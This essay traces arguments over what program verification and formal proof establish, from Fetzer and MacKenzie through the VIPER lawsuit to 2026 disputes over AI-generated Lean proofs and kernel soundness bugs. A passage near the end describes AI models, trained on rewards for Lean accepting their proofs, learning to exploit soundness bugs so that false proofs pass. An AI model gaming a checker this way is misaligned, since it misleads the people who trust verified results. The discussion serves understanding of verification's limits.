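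John Dobson and Brian Randell, whom the editor invited to put the dispute in perspective, thought verifiers had oversold their work. They also thought Fetzer had confused the reasons why a program runs correctly with people's reasons for believing that it will. A proof gives people reasons for that belief by showing that certain errors are impossible. This criticism doesn't challenge Fetzer's premises about causal systems, but it explains how an inconclusive proof can still be good evidence.

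Barwise treated verification as ordinary applied mathematics. Engineers prove theorems about a model and rely on them as far as the model fits the world, and he thought models of computers fitted unusually well because people design computers and understand them. He accepted Fetzer's point about certainty but not the pessimism he took Fetzer to draw from it. He worried more about the setting in which a computer works. Many faults in finished programs arise from situations or users that nobody anticipated, and he wrote that modelling the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling a user.

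An exchange in Fetzer's 1990 Usenet thread shows how easily this happens. Ralph Johnson of the University of Illinois mentioned the Therac-25, a radiation machine that had killed patients, and suggested putting a check in the one subroutine that turned on the beam, so that everyone would know the program could never set a fatal amount of power. Nancy Leveson, another of the ten and an expert witness in two lawsuits over the accidents, replied that the machine had released the correct radiation, but the filter that should have weakened it before it reached the patient was not in place. Johnson's check could therefore have worked perfectly without saving anyone. Leveson blamed bad programming, so verification might have helped, but only if someone had thought to put the filter in the specification.

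John McCarthy, who invented the programming language Lisp, wrote an unpublished memo in September 1989 titled *The very idea of program verification*. He listed what can go wrong after a proof: the machine may break, the manual may misdescribe it, the compiler or the proof checker may contain errors, and the specification may not express what the customer wanted. For programs that act on the world, he proposed two kinds of specification, with names borrowed from the philosophy of language. An illocutionary specification covers what a program does with its inputs and outputs, and a perlocutionary one covers the effect it should have.

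McCarthy's example was a program that controls landings at an airport. Its illocutionary specification might require it to clear a plane to land only after it has received a signal that the previous plane has left the runway. Whether the program does this is a purely mathematical question. The perlocutionary specification is that the planes land safely, which also depends on accurate sensors and obedient pilots. With a mathematical theory of sensors, pilots and planes, a verifier could prove that the first specification implies the second, but only within the theory. McCarthy's distinction marked the gap that Fetzer had identified and gave verifiers a way to work on both kinds of specification. He still rejected the conclusions of both critical papers, and complained that neither had considered the verification literature in detail.

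Among verifiers, Avra Cohn came closest to Fetzer's view. At Cambridge she had worked on proofs about VIPER, a microprocessor that later became the subject of a lawsuit. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989) she argued that logic applies neither to a physical chip nor to its designers' intentions. Engineers can observe and measure a chip, and designers can write down what they intend, but nobody can prove that a written description matches either one. A hardware proof therefore covers only the relation between two descriptions, such as what the chip should do and how its parts work together. The ten had recommended one of her technical reports on VIPER. Fetzer also cited her as a verifier who understood the issue, but noted that she had signed a letter rejecting his analysis.

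Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld, tried to refute Fetzer with a counterexample, which he restated in a mailing-list post titled *Fetzer* (2019). It is a specification logically equivalent to "true", so a one-step proof shows that every program satisfies it, including one running on real hardware. Logic alone can therefore sometimes verify a physical program. But the specification rules out no behaviour, so the proof gives no information about how the program will perform and doesn't refute Fetzer's claim about guaranteeing performance. To challenge that claim, Ladkin would need a specification that the machine could violate.

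### From machines to mathematical questions

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, apply Fetzer's argument to pure mathematics. They replace the physical machine with a mathematical question as mathematicians understand it. Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the question. To check that by machine, someone would have to write the question in formal language, and then ask whether this second version was faithful. They conclude that the regress can end only in a human judgement. The argument shows that the last step is informal, but not that a human must take it, since an AI model can also read a statement and judge what it means. People would then need a reason to trust the model's judgement.

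Careful people do get such statements wrong. The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the usual stack of oranges, whose density is π/√18, or about 74%. Thomas Hales led a project that proved it formally. Inside a ball of radius r, the density can exceed that figure by a small error of up to c/r, where c is a constant. Kallel and El Louadi cite a 2017 note pointing out that Hales had let c depend on the arrangement, but the intended statement needs one c for all arrangements.

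They also measured the Lean files for the ten results that OpenAI released on 1 August 2026. The proofs took up 20.6 megabytes, and the statements, which a person must read to see what the proofs establish, took up 55.6 kilobytes, or about a quarter of one percent of the total. But the statements introduced 218 definitions, even for notions such as NP, a standard class of computational problems, and a reader must check each of these as well as the theorems. OpenAI recorded the work as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI agents had reviewed it. Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge that people may have read the statements without recording it. Some of the checking could be mechanical, because where Lean's library defines the same notion, someone can try to prove the two definitions equivalent.

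Their main case is the result on Connes's rigidity conjecture. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. Mathematicians can use any group to build an algebra, called its group von Neumann algebra, which may lose much of the information about the group. Alain Connes conjectured that nothing is lost for groups that have a rigidity property called property (T) and satisfy the infinite conjugacy class condition, so two such groups with the same algebra must be the same. Under that condition, which Weisstein states in *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, the group is infinite, and so is the conjugacy class of every element except the identity.

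OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture by constructing different groups with the same algebra. Zhou (2026) explains the idea in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*. Each group combines a commutative group D with a second group H that acts on it. The algebra depends on how H moves the points of a space built from D, but it can lose the rule for adding elements of D. OpenAI kept H the same and changed D. The resulting groups differ because adding any element of D to itself gives zero in one version, while the other has elements that return to zero only after four additions.

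Within a day a critique appeared, claiming that the groups did not satisfy the infinite conjugacy class condition. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted it, and commentators found an apparent error in the critique's group theory. According to Kallel and El Louadi, the institution its author listed seemed to exist only as a website, and the text looked machine-generated. Four weeks later they still considered the dispute unresolved, and had found no public record of a specialist who had read the 223-line formal statement and said what it meant. In September the mathematics account theHigherGeometer (2026) posted the critique's abstract, which said that Lean had checked its objections too, without errors or gaps.

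A statement and its negation cannot both have sound proofs, so if Lean accepted both proofs, they must concern different statements. Someone has to read the statements to find out which one is about Connes's conjecture, and this supports Kallel and El Louadi's general point. But the particular objection is a poor example of it. They say themselves that OpenAI's formal statement includes the infinite conjugacy class condition and defines it in the standard way, so Lean checked that the groups satisfy it. A counterexample needs only some groups with the right properties, so it doesn't matter whether these groups match an informal description of the construction.

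Kallel and El Louadi raise a better question about property (T), which OpenAI's definition tests only on spaces up to a certain size in Lean's hierarchy of types. They leave open whether this restriction matters. It does not matter for these groups because they are countable, so any failure of property (T) would already show up in a space small enough for the definition to cover.

Even if someone found a flaw in OpenAI's construction, the conjecture would still be false, because Zhou refuted it with a different pair of groups. Zhou constructed them with the help of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and had a preliminary manuscript by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. Zhou revised and checked the whole argument, and Lean checked selected parts of it. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found no substantive error in OpenAI's construction, and the issues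 it identified mainly concerned notation and exposition.

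## MacKenzie: two meanings of proof and who decides between them

In the essay that Hersh reprinted, MacKenzie attributes the disputes to two ideals of proof in modern culture. One is formal proof, which a machine can check, and the other is rigorous argument, which persuades a reader who understands it. David Hilbert proposed the notion of formal proof in the 1920s as a simple model of mathematical reasoning for mathematicians to study. He didn't expect them to write their own proofs that way. Computers later made formal proofs practical to write, and people then had to choose between the two ideals.

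### The authority of logic and the authority of mathematics

Each ideal draws on a different discipline. Logic supplies the notation for formal proof and standards by which ordinary mathematics looks careless. In 1957 the logician Peter Nidditch claimed that mathematicians had never published "a single valid proof in the logical sense". Defenders of rigorous argument take their examples from mathematics. The two disciplines are further apart than outsiders might expect. One interviewee told MacKenzie, "I was going to be a mathematician, so I didn't learn any logic."

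MacKenzie thought formal proof and rigorous argument each had virtues the other lacked. Formal proof avoids relying on intuitions about meaning, which can mislead, and mechanical checking guards against wishful thinking in the long, intricate proofs that verifiers need. A rigorous argument is usually short enough for a person to take in as a whole. A typing error in it rarely matters, because its overall structure is what persuades the reader. Other people can also reuse or improve that structure.

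MacKenzie read the 1979 article as an extreme case in which defenders of one ideal of proof deny that the other is proof at all. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis took the proofs in mathematics journals as their standard and concluded that a verifier's output fell short of it. Nidditch had done the reverse. This reading fits the article's argument about readers, but it leaves out the objections about changing code and unclear specifications, which apply equally to both kinds of proof.

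MacKenzie did not claim that people's training determines which side they take. Logicians also write rigorous arguments when they prove theorems about formal systems. Recent comments on Lean support him, since mathematicians have appealed to both ideals. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Hales values mathematics above all for its consistency and "unparalleled reliability", and describes formal proof as an exhaustive check. This was a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, which DeMillo and Lipton mistakenly credit to Tao. A month later Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results checked in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He doesn't consider himself to know that such a result is true until he has studied it and convinced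 himself.

Many specialists think a rigorous argument is the outline of a formal proof, which should make the two ideals easy to reconcile. But the formal proof may not follow the written argument, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. When an AI model translates a written proof into Lean, success often means only that Lean accepts some proof of the theorem. The model may have changed the argument, so the Lean proof doesn't show that the written one is correct. They found such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up. If the formal statement is right, the theorem still holds, but Lean hasn't checked the argument that people would read.

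Bastounis and colleagues also show that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem that no program can solve. This worst-case result doesn't indicate how often translations of actual papers go wrong.

### What "verified" means

In his essay, MacKenzie discusses Fetzer in one sentence of a footnote, where he describes Fetzer's critique as largely a point that specialists already accept. Specialists agree that nobody can give a mathematical proof about a physical chip or a customer's intentions. They use "verified" to mean that a mathematical model of the design corresponds to the specification, but a layperson may take it to mean that the system is well designed and cannot fail.

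Some verifiers spell this out for their users. *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the machine-checked proofs of seL4, an operating-system kernel. Its developers assume that the hardware behaves as their formal model predicts, that nobody has tampered with it, and that it runs within its operating conditions. The list is a clear statement of relative verification in Fetzer's sense.

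It is therefore puzzling that ten verifiers were so angry with him. MacKenzie's essay does not explain why, but the gap it describes suggests an answer. Fetzer thought people would take the word "verification" as a promise of certainty. The ten thought uninformed readers would conclude from his article that verification was worthless, and in their letter they called it dangerous for that reason. If this inference is right, the two sides disagreed less about what a proof can establish than about which misunderstanding would do more harm. The dispute may also have mattered more because the field relied heavily on defence agencies for its funding.

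Misunderstandings of this kind can affect safety. MacKenzie found that fatal accidents involving computers result more often from how people and machines interact than from failures of the computer itself, and that users' undue trust contributes to them. In *Proof and the computer*, MacKenzie (1996) warned that verifiers must resist commercial and regulatory temptations to claim certainty.

Thirty years later, people still argue over what the word covers. In February 2026 the firm Symbolic Software accused Cryspen, which sells verified cryptographic software, of evading reports of six vulnerabilities. According to Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026), Cryspen replied with 1,570 words on the strengths and limits of formal verification but did not acknowledge four of the six. The two most serious were in a library that the messaging service Signal relies on. This is one side's account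 of a bitter quarrel, but a customer who sees "verified" on a company's products can't easily tell which parts the proofs cover.

"Checked in Lean" can mislead in the same way. The Xena Project says Lean code gives readers an important signal, but if an AI model wrote the code, they must run some tests on it first. As of mid-November, nobody had systematically run such tests for OpenAI's October manuscripts. The three that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had come without Lean code.

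### The VIPER lawsuit

In 1987 MacKenzie and two colleagues, Peláez and Fleck, predicted that a court might soon have to rule on what a mathematical proof is. They reasoned from past disputes in mathematics. Eighteenth-century mathematicians had manipulated infinitely small quantities in ways their successors rejected, and early in the twentieth century mathematicians argued over which rules of logic apply to infinite sets. Those disputes stayed among academics, but once companies sold products as proved and regulators asked for proofs, somebody would have a financial reason to challenge a proof.

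Four years later, a dispute over the VIPER microprocessor nearly proved them right. Computer scientists at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, part of Britain's Ministry of Defence, had designed VIPER for uses that demanded unusual reliability. Charter Technologies licensed parts of the technology, but sales were disappointing, largely for reasons unrelated to the proof. In 1991 Charter sued the ministry, alleging among other things that nobody had proved the design to be a correct implementation of its specification.

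Nobody had found a fault in the chips, whose design had gone through an unprecedented amount of testing, simulation and mathematical analysis. The case was about whether the chain of reasoning from the specification to the detailed design was strong and complete enough to count as a proof, not about what the designers had or had not done. Some verifiers, including Brock and Hunt of the American company Computational Logic, thought it was not.

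Martyn Thomas, head of the software house Praxis, gave the most explicit defence. In an email of June 1991 he warned against reserving the word "proof" for what theorem provers produce, since most of mathematics would then be unproven. He wrote that the social processes of proof were "good enough for engineers and other disciplines, good enough for mathematicians". Thomas was defending a verified chip with the same idea that DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis had used to attack verification. He had trained as a biochemist, which supports MacKenzie's view that people can draw on the authority of mathematics whatever their background. The ministry's position was more awkward, because in the same year it issued an interim standard for safety-critical software that favoured formal proof over rigorous argument where the need for assurance was greatest.

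Charter went bankrupt before the High Court could hear the case. MacKenzie thought the court could hardly have avoided deciding what proof consists in, but a judge might have asked only what Charter was entitled to understand by "proof" when it took the licence. The answer would have dealt with the difference between the specialist and lay meanings for that one contract, without choosing between the two ideals of proof.

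### Disputes within formal proof

MacKenzie predicted litigation over the internal structure of formal proofs in *Negotiating Arithmetic, Constructing Proof* (1993). Even if everyone agreed that a proof must be formal, they could still disagree about how to build one. When he wrote his essay in the late 1990s, VIPER was still the only dispute about formal verification that had led to a lawsuit.

The parties might disagree about which logic to use. Classical logic includes the law of the excluded middle, by which every meaningful statement is either true or false. With this law, one can prove that an irrational number raised to an irrational power is sometimes rational. If √2 raised to the power √2 is rational, it is an example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives 2, which is rational. This argument is not valid in constructive logic because it doesn't show which of the two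 cases provides the example. The designer of one theorem prover told MacKenzie that including the law had been simply "a marketing decision", although mathematicians had once quarrelled bitterly over such proofs.

In ordinary logic, a contradiction also implies every statement. Suppose that p and its negation are both theorems. From p it follows that "p or q" is true for any statement q, and since p is false, q must be true. Relevance logic blocks this inference. MacKenzie mentions efforts to automate relevance logic for databases, where contradictory entries should not allow a program to infer arbitrary conclusions.

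Verifiers also disagreed about decision procedures, which are algorithms that determine whether statements of a certain kind are true. These procedures typically return "true" or "false" without a formal proof. Some interviewees wanted formal proofs that the procedures themselves were correct, and one said that using an unverified procedure was "like selling your soul to the Devil". Others considered decision procedures harmless and necessary.

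Even computer arithmetic can be a matter of agreement. A binary computer can store one third only approximately, so designers have to decide how to round it. MacKenzie showed that engineers negotiated the main standard for such arithmetic because they could not deduce it from mathematics alone. Anyone proving that a program calculates correctly must therefore decide which arithmetic counts as correct.

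In the 1990s specialists were content to use whichever logic suited the task. MacKenzie suspected that they might struggle to defend this practice under cross-examination by a well-briefed lawyer, because anyone who defends a rule of inference has to use such rules to do it. Lewis Carroll wrote about this difficulty in his dialogue *What the Tortoise said to Achilles*, and a 2002 review of MacKenzie's book in The British Journal for the History of Science borrowed the title. Carroll's Tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but not its conclusion. Achilles adds a premise stating that the conclusion follows from the others. The Tortoise accepts that too but still refuses the conclusion, so Achilles has to add another premise, and so on forever.

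### Bugs in theorem provers

People who rely on formal proof must also trust the program that checks it. Designers of theorem provers told MacKenzie that they had found bugs that would have let their programs prove statements known to be false. They had found few such bugs and fixed them as they found them. No interviewee reported that a bug had caused a false result that was not readily detected, but no designer seemed able to guarantee that no bugs remained. The interviewees also could not have reported a false result that nobody had noticed.

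Most insiders worried more about bad specifications than about faulty provers. One told MacKenzie that a faulty prover was "quite a small risk". Lawrence Paulson, who created the prover Isabelle, took the same view in a mailing-list thread started by Schmalz (2012). He had seen many pieces of work spoiled by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms and proofs of irrelevant properties, but none by a soundness bug, which allows a prover to accept a false statement.

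DeMillo and Lipton cite *Mechanizing Proof* for the "near-catastrophic consequences" of machine-checked proofs based on inconsistent axioms. They don't name the case or give a page number, and MacKenzie's essay, which draws on the same research, mentions no such case. His interviewees' testimony doesn't refute the claim, because even a prover with no bugs will derive nonsense from inconsistent axioms. Paulson's remark about incorrect axioms makes the general danger believable, but it doesn't show that the consequences were nearly catastrophic.

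In the summer of 2026, several people using AI models found soundness bugs in Lean. The most serious were in its kernel, the part that checks every proof. According to the Lean (2026) release notes of 22 July, Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. Collatz conjectured that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

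Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a separate checker called nanoda. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that if a data type's definition never used one of its parameters, the kernel could drop that parameter without checking whether it made sense. A malformed parameter could then lead to a proof of anything. Lean's ordinary input system would have caught the error, but a program could bypass it and send the definition straight to the kernel.

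DeMillo and Lipton blame nanoda's failure on "shared architectural blind spots". De Moura's account contradicts this. Nanoda did check the parameters that the kernel missed, and it accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug in a version that was a week out of date. The phrase better describes a third checker, lean4lean, which had the same bug as the kernel because its developer had copied that part of the kernel's design.

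In September the security firm Trail of Bits published a screenshot of Lean apparently approving a tiny, nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The firm's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces this to an error outside the kernel, in how Lean extracts part of a text string.

AI models make such bugs more worrying than they were in the 1990s. A developer who rewards a model whenever Lean accepts its proof also rewards it for finding a bug that lets a false proof through. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a bet about whether a false Lean proof will get past scrutiny within a year. One party bets that one will, because this kind of training produces models that cheat. The Collatz disproof attracted attention because the conjecture is famous, but a false lemma about an obscure object might go unnoticed.

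Lean's developers have responded with more checkers. When MacKenzie wrote, several specialists recommended independent checking, but few practised it. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes a command that runs a proof through four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of the four, con-leche, under close human supervision, and proved that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. Con-leche therefore cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory is inconsistent or the software running it malfunctions. To guard against such malfunctions, Lean's developers added a version written in Rust, a different programming language.

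MacKenzie had observed that nobody had formally verified an entire theorem prover. Researchers later came close with Milawa. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* reports a proof that its kernel is sound down to the machine code. None of this provides absolute certainty, because the proof about con-leche was checked by Lean's official kernel, and Gödel showed that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. But several programs would now have to accept a false proof, which is much less likely than one program accepting it.

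### Reviews and objections

Reviewers took the 1979 article more seriously than Fetzer's. Richard Clayton, a security researcher at Cambridge, wrote in Times Higher Education (*Tale of leaky data, bugs and spooks*, 2002) that the earlier paper "still rings true", while Fetzer's critique "smacks of philosophers dancing on pinheads". In American Scientist, Hayes called Fetzer's objection "somewhat beside the point" because software proofs usually fail on lesser obstacles first. His example was the instruction x = y + 1, which seems to change only x. If x and y are two names for the same place in memory, it also changes y, and a proof that assumes y stays the same will fail.

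Fetzer also fits MacKenzie's two ideals less well than DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis do. He agreed with most verifiers that a genuine proof is formal, but disagreed with them about what such a proof could establish about a machine. MacKenzie therefore discusses him alongside the gap between specialist and lay meanings. MacKenzie's other question, who has the authority to decide, suits this dispute better. Fetzer, a philosopher, had judged a technical field in its main journal, and his ten critics replied that he didn't know its literature.

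The mathematician Philip Davis, who largely agreed with MacKenzie, thought that mathematics had many cultures, each with its own ways of accepting a result. In *Some Random Thoughts Generated by Reading the Article of Donald Mackenzie*, he wrote that pure mathematicians, logicians and even physicists had claimed to own the subject, and that nobody did. He had used the fact that π is transcendental in his own work without ever reading a proof of it. He also pointed to the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems. The institute required a solution to be published in a refereed journal, generally accepted for two years and then approved by its own committee. Davis concluded that, in practice, a proof is valid when qualified experts agree that it is.

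Davis's examples show how people come to accept proofs, but not how often they are right to do so, and the same is true of much of MacKenzie's account. An engineer choosing a chip for an aircraft needs to know how often verified designs fail, which a fair description of both ideals of proof does not show. Haigh also found it hard to tell from the book how proof fitted into the wider development of software engineering, and noted that its index has no entry for "formal methods".

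Clayton read the book as a history of how verification "came to promise so much and deliver so little", and wrote that fifty years of work had produced nothing of significant practical use. MacKenzie's chronology includes counterexamples, such as the formally verified software that began protecting trains on a Paris commuter line in 1989. MacKenzie wrote that neither the variety of proofs nor the lack of absolute certainty was an argument against verification, which had already found errors that conventional methods had missed. Many insiders told him that proofs could eventually satisfy both ideals, with every step formal and an overall structure that people can follow.
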